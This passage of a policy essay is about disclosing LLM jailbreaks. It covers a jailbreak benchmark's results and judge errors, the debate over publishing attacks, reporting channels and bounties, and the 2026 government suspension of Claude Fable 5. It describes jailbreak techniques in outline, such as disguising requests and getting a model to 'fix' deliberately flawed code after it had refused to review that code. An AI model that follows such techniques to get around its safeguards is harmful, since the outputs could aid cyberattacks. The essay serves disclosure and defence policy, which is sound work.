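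### What the benchmark found

The benchmark tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 types of harm. It then disguised the same requests with known jailbreaks, and the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

The attack affected the smaller models much more than the larger ones. The three smaller models became worse by about 21 points on average. Since the average across all eight models was 7.57 points worse, the five larger ones must have improved by about half a point on average. Three of those five, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it.

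That may be real resistance, but a model can also look safe because it did not understand the disguised request, or because it refuses anything that resembles a jailbreak, even when the underlying request is harmless. The judge may also have misread some answers. Maple and colleagues cannot yet distinguish between these explanations.

The rate of unsafe answers varied almost as much across attack categories as across models. The two most effective categories produced unsafe answers 35.7% and 32.8% of the time, while four others stayed between 12.0% and 14.9%, barely above the rate with no attack. The consortium excluded one other attack from the results because its judge could not evaluate it.

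The judge is the biggest weakness. Compared with human labels, it labeled 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe and 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe. At those error rates, it would label at least 37.9% of responses as unsafe even for a perfectly safe model, but the benchmark reports rates of 11% and 19%. The error rates were measured on a separate set of 859 responses, so the judge must have wrongly flagged far fewer safe responses on the benchmark. It is not known how many fewer, or whether the judge wrongly flagged more responses to disguised requests than to plain ones, which would distort the reported increase.

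Some of the samples are also small. The lowest starting rate, 1.56% for violent crimes, is three unsafe responses out of 192. That category had the largest increase, to 16.67%. The rise is too large to be due to chance, but its exact size is unreliable.

### Does publicity get classes fixed?

Attacks from published papers still had a large effect on the three smaller models, so publicity alone does not reliably lead developers to fix jailbreaks. The results for the larger models are consistent with publicity helping, since their developers may have learned from the same papers.

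The benchmark can't settle the question, because it doesn't compare the same attack class before and after it became public, or public classes with secret ones. It also covers only open-weight models. Publicity can improve the next version of such a model, but not the copies people already have. An earlier version of the benchmark found an increase of 19.8 points, compared with 7.57 in this one, but Maple and colleagues warn against reading the drop as progress because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed.

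0DIN's figures for Claude suggest that a company with a hosted model can make rapid progress against known jailbreaks. They don't show that publicity was responsible, because some of those jailbreaks may have reached Anthropic through private reports. A better test would publish one class, report a similar one only to developers, and follow both through several generations of models. A secret set of attacks like MLCommons' would help, because developers could not train on the prompts. The set would have to stay the same from one version to the next.

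### The case for publishing everything

The best defensive result so far relied on openly published materials. Peng and colleagues built their six attacks with a public toolkit, took their harmful requests from the set that Zou and colleagues released in 2023, and used a judge from JailbreakBench, an open benchmark. If all those groups had kept their materials private, the experiment would have been much harder to run. Peng and colleagues also published their attacks and defences, so others can check whether the filter works.

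Many researchers still consider it normal to publish attacks. JailbreakBench requires people who submit attacks to make them public, according to Maple and colleagues. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) also releases its altered prompts, on the grounds that they rework already public requests and contain no new attack.

Publication can also put pressure on developers. When only one company answers a private warning, as eWeek reported of the poetry study, the finder has good reason to think the others will act only if customers and journalists start asking questions. This old argument for full disclosure is convincing for companies that can update their models quickly, but weaker for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

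A benchmark can be partly public. MLCommons' ordinary safety benchmark, AILuminate, has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, divided between a public practice set and a private official test. Researchers can study the public half, and a model that does much better on it than on the private half has probably overfit to the public prompts. The jailbreak benchmark could similarly publish older attacks that no longer work well.

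Openness has another drawback, unrelated to attackers reading the papers. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that the field rewards people more for breaking systems than for protecting them. Zhang sorted the works cited in 16 major reviews of AI security and found 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In 15 other surveys where Zhang could calculate a ratio, the average was 2.15 to 1. An attack paper needs to show only one success, perhaps against one version of one model under favourable conditions, but reviewers expect a defence to hold against many attacks, including ones designed to beat it, without making the model less useful.

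The counts are weaker evidence than the argument. They cover everything from face recognition to stolen training data, not just jailbreaks, and the most lopsided reviews were about particular kinds of attack, so they cited more attack papers. One review of defences against jailbreaks cited more defence papers. Companies also keep many of their defences secret, so the published record looks more one-sided than the work itself.

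Zhang wants defence work to be better rewarded rather than fewer attack papers to be published. Partial disclosure doesn't change the rewards much, because a team can withhold its prompts and still get credit for a new attack. Newspapers around the world covered adversarial poetry without seeing any of the harmful poems, while Peng and colleagues' filter, which might have helped stop those poems, is known mainly to specialists.

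## Who gets the withheld details, and who decides?

People who withhold an attack method from the public usually still share it with someone. MLCommons shows its jailbreaks to authorised reviewers, and Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about their cryptographic findings before they told the public. Partial disclosure therefore often means giving a few people the full details, and its effect depends on who those people are.

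| Who might get the details | What they can do with them | Why a finder might hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| The developer of the flawed system | Fix it | The developer may ignore or bury the report |
| Rival developers | Check and fix their own systems | Every extra company may leak |
| Governments | Protect their networks, warn others, order companies to act | Their spies may use the attack |
| Large infrastructure firms | Protect millions of customers at once | Smaller competitors stay exposed |
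| Everyone else | Check the claim and test their own defences | Attackers are among them |

Insiders can start work on a fix immediately, while outsiders face the extra risk that comes with any warning and get general advice at best. Some outsiders benefit indirectly. When a cloud company fixes its servers, the small firms that rent them are safe without having heard of the flaw. A hospital that runs its own servers has to follow the public advice, press its suppliers for a date for the fix, or move to a provider that knows the details.

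Outside experts can also look for clues and explain them, which experts briefed on the withheld details usually can't do. As Soghoian understands it, the people who know the December 2026 findings are sworn to secrecy, and anyone who talks risks losing access to the biggest news of their career. Briefing more experts therefore leaves fewer who can tell the public how worried to be.

### Leaks from inside the circle

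Giving the withheld details to a larger group protects more people but makes a leak more likely. Suppose each member has a 1% chance of leaking before a fix is ready, independently of the others. The chance that nothing leaks before then is 89% with 12 members, 61% with 50 and 13% with 200. The 1% is hypothetical, but groups do grow this much.

Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave selected organisations its flaw-finding model Mythos, began with 12 partners. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic added about 40 American software companies in consultation with US security agencies, then proposed 111 more organisations, many of them abroad. The administration approved the list, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 others. According to The Washington Post, one was a South Korean telecommunications firm that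 the administration suspected of ties to China. Other reports named the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. The partners received a tool rather than the details of an attack, but the dispute was still about who could be trusted and who had the right to choose.

Since 2008, Microsoft's Active Protections Program has given member security companies technical details of flaws shortly before the monthly patches, so that their products can recognise attacks from the first day. In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for leaking confidential material about a Windows flaw.

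In a more serious case in 2025, Microsoft notified members about flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, on June 24, July 3 and July 7. Attackers began to exploit the flaws on July 7, a day before Microsoft released a patch, which turned out to be incomplete. They broke into hundreds of organisations, and Microsoft attributed early attacks to groups based in China. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove that a member leaked the details. A researcher had demonstrated the attack at a hacking contest in Berlin that May, and someone else could have found the flaws independently. Microsoft investigated a possible leak but didn't publicly confirm one.

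That August, Microsoft stopped sending demonstration code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, such as China, which since 2021 has required reports within 48 hours. These members now get a written description at the same time as the patch. Microsoft thus applied partial disclosure among its own members, moving some from step 5 on the scale of detail to about step 3. The change makes a leak less useful, but customers of the Chinese security firms also lose their head start.

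### How does a jailbreak reach someone who can fix it?

The opposite problem is that many finders can't get their discovery to the right people. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products. It found that 36% had no channel for reporting a flaw and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Companies usually accepted reports of problems that resemble ordinary security flaws. Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) was in scope 90% of the time and prompt injection 71%, but jailbreaks only 27%.

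Some of these companies may have a reasonable excuse, because many in the sample build applications on other companies' models and often can't fix a jailbreak themselves. The companies that train the most capable models don't have that excuse. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic among them offer a definite route for reporting a jailbreak, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google offers a thumbs-down button, which leaves no room to describe a method. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

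This is one researcher's experience, but disorganisation may not be the only reason for such silence. Legal scholars have warned that when a company records a risk, it creates evidence that victims could later use to show negligence, so it may prefer not to acknowledge the report.

The existing routes for sharing withheld details come with conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic each run a bounty programme for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A researcher has to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement, and the company then grades the report by criteria the researcher can't see. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed them. It is unclear whether a participant whose jailbreak works on several companies' models may tell the other companies.

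Anthropic applies a different rule to flaws it finds in other people's software, and has promised to publish its reports on them by a deadline. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out the principles for handling these flaws but generally does not cover what outside researchers report to Anthropic.

### The case for confidentiality

There is a good argument for the stricter rule. Unlike most software patches, a fix for a jailbreak may block only some versions of the attack, so publishing the original could help people find versions that still work. If the jailbreak produces instructions for a biological weapon, nobody can take them back. A finder who publishes such a jailbreak on a fixed date therefore risks many lives if the fix is inadequate.

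This is a strong argument for keeping prompts and harmful answers secret, perhaps permanently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree, and would let confidentiality agreements cover both. But the argument doesn't justify hiding that a serious jailbreak existed, how bad it was, or how long the company took to fix it. Attackers would gain little from knowing that a company had fixed a serious jailbreak in March, but customers and governments would learn a lot. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline, and tell governments and other affected developers sooner.

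Total secrecy can also drive researchers away from official reporting channels. Anthropic has argued that a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market if there is no proper, well-paid way to report it. Other researchers refuse to sign confidentiality agreements and post their findings on X, where they help defenders and attackers at the same time.

Anthropic now runs a more open programme for jailbreaks that make Fable 5 help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit one without signing an agreement, publish it at a time coordinated with Anthropic, and report it to other companies, though Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this programme differs from the weapons programme because of outside pressure, not the severity of the risk. That is plausible, since it followed the government's intervention over Fable 5. But defenders can patch the software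 that a cyberattack targets, so the two programmes probably should differ somewhat.

### One report for many companies

The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so it makes sense for one organisation to take the report and pass it on. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to share such information under an agreement. Outsiders don't know how much the members use this agreement, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish that information.

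One longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would take reports all year, grade them by one public standard, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Companies would get a limited embargo, after which the finder could publish and receive a bounty. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how quickly its developer fixed them.

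CERT's coordination centre has already done part of a clearinghouse's job. In March 2025 it began notifying companies about two jailbreaks that worked on most major chatbots, and it published them on April 25. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists seven notified companies. Five had 50 days' notice, Meta had 38 and X had 17. The centre wrote that various companies had changed their services, but its list contains a statement from only one, DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in its system's design. A clearinghouse can tell companies about a jailbreak, but it cannot make them respond or fix it.

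In July 2026, university researchers released a tool called FLARE-AI that makes such reports easier to send. Its designers studied 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, according to the paper *FLARE-AI*. A finder fills out one form, and the tool sends it to everyone who needs it. One recipient is the CERT centre, whose experts review the report and can arrange disclosure with all the affected companies, as Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* explains. Only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports when the tool launched, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

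Any central collection of working jailbreaks would also be an attractive target for thieves. A clearinghouse could reduce that risk by deleting the prompts once companies confirmed a fix, but it could not then test later models against them.

### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government acted on a jailbreak that it did not describe publicly. On June 9, Anthropic had released Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5 but has strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around the safeguards and told the company. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House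 ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. That evening the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter did not specify the danger and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. The company called the jailbreak narrow because it essentially consisted of asking the model to fix the flaws in a particular piece of code. It said the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. Fortune's *How a warning from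 Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) summarises a different account from White House adviser David Sacks. He said that a highly credible partner had found the jailbreak, and that the administration acted reluctantly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

Outsiders could not judge who was right without the report, because the dispute was about how dangerous this particular jailbreak was. The existence of a jailbreak did not resolve the dispute, since Anthropic had said at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) notes that British government testers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours.

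Anthropic had privately shown the report to one outside expert, Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers gave the model code with known or deliberately planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and the researchers then took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that tested the fixes. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work. Other security experts signed an open letter against the export controls without having read the report.

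Moussouris is well qualified, and she told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic chose her, and a review by one expert selected by an interested party is a poor substitute for an independent review.

Anthropic's fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), came out on June 30. It disclosed that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement did not mention. This may be one of the scripts Moussouris described, because code that tests whether a patch works can also demonstrate the attack. Anthropic reported that all eight other models it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. But readers of the first statement did not know about the exploit, so they could not debate how much it mattered.

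Anthropic also trained a filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it blocks harmless coding requests more often too, as Moussouris had predicted. The government lifted the controls that day, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on rules for future models, and he kept the right to reimpose the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

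The government has still explained little about the order. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation, not on a phone call. Other departments had not reviewed it, and Kessler said they did not have to. For the evaluation, he cited the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is unclear what evaluation supported the order, unless officials have unreleased evidence.

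The administration had a case for acting first. It reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model within days, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop. A shutdown can be reversed, unlike a successful attack on a power grid. This justifies shutting the model down for a few days while experts check the evidence, but not withholding the evidence from them.

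Secrecy also protected very little once the models were switched off, because attackers could no longer use the jailbreak on Fable. According to Anthropic, other models would do the same work without a jailbreak. Officials could have let several independent testers try the technique on Fable and its competitors in a closed setting, which would probably have answered the main question within days. Companies that used Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws in their own software also lost access to it, and a group of American organisations got it back only after two weeks.

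### Who grades the danger?

CNAS, a Washington think tank, wants a permanent process for such cases. CAISI and the NSA would receive new jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on many companies' models and decide how much to tell the public. They would assess how many kinds of request each jailbreak works on, whether it still works in long conversations and tasks, how dangerous the answers are, and how many people could obtain it. The government would then respond in proportion, from asking for a patch to cutting off access.

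After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, that it had worked on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the last. The score depends on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many different attacks does it help with?
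- How little work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?

If the answer to the first question is zero, the jailbreak is level 0 and the grading stops. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had made a model find the flaw before anyone else could, that would have been serious. Every scanner now detects it, so the same behaviour scores zero today. By Anthropic's account of its tests, Amazon's jailbreak would probably score zero too.

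A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score 0 on the last question, how easily attackers can get it, so a company can lower a jailbreak's severity rating by persuading its finder to stay silent. Secrecy reduces the immediate danger, but it doesn't stop others from discovering the technique, and Amazon's researchers needed only days to find theirs. A better score would estimate how soon someone else would find the technique independently.

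Graders may raise the final level above the calculated score, for instance when no quick fix exists, but may never lower it. This gives some protection against a company that wants to play down a problem, but the company still assigns the scores used to calculate the level. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting finders appeal to an independent expert and publishing how often a company's leaders overrule that expert.

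### When the defender is also an attacker

Governments may also keep a flaw secret because they want to use it, and this can lead to serious harm. The NSA, which both spies and defends against attacks, reportedly exploited a Windows flaw for more than five years. It warned Microsoft after learning that its attack tools were at risk, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. In May, the WannaCry worm used it to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals that had not installed the patch.

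The US government decides such cases through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules it published in 2017. When an agency learns of a flaw that isn't publicly known, it submits the flaw to a board that includes the CIA, the NSA and departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security. The board weighs the flaw's value for spying and law enforcement against the danger to American companies and the public. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government tells the vendor, normally within seven business days. If not, the board must reconsider at least once a year.

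The government says that disclosure is the right choice in the vast majority of cases. Outsiders can't check this, because they don't see the cases. The first published count, for 2023, listed 39 disclosed flaws, ten of which the board had considered in an earlier year and presumably withheld then. It didn't include the number of flaws the government was still withholding.

How much harm that does depends on how often others find the same flaws. In Ablon's study, the median rate at which flaws became public through someone else was 5.7% a year. At that rate, a flaw that an agency keeps for five years has about a 25% chance of becoming public this way. The flaws' average lifetime implies a rate of 13% a year, which would raise the chance to about 50%. Neither estimate includes discoveries by rival spy agencies.

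The NSA also runs the board's secretariat. Some flaws never reach the board, and confidentiality agreements can keep them from it, much as they keep jailbreaks from the public. In 2016 the FBI said it could not submit the method it had paid for to open a terrorist's iPhone, because it had not bought the technical details. Soghoian argues that the process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. If so, the NSA would not have to submit a cipher-breaking method to the board under the published rules, however it learned of it. Soghoian wants people outside the intelligence agencies and the national security apparatus to take part in these decisions, which would require more than giving civilian departments a vote.

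AI companies will soon send the government many more undisclosed details of attacks and software flaws. Anthropic has promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and to take part in a government clearinghouse for software flaws, established by a presidential order in June 2026. NSA experts could help judge these reports, as CNAS proposes. But the NSA could also find a use for a jailbreak that worked on a foreign army's AI assistant, which would give it a reason to delay telling the developer. CAISI could prevent this by receiving the reports itself and notifying every affected developer by a fixed deadline that the NSA could not extend.
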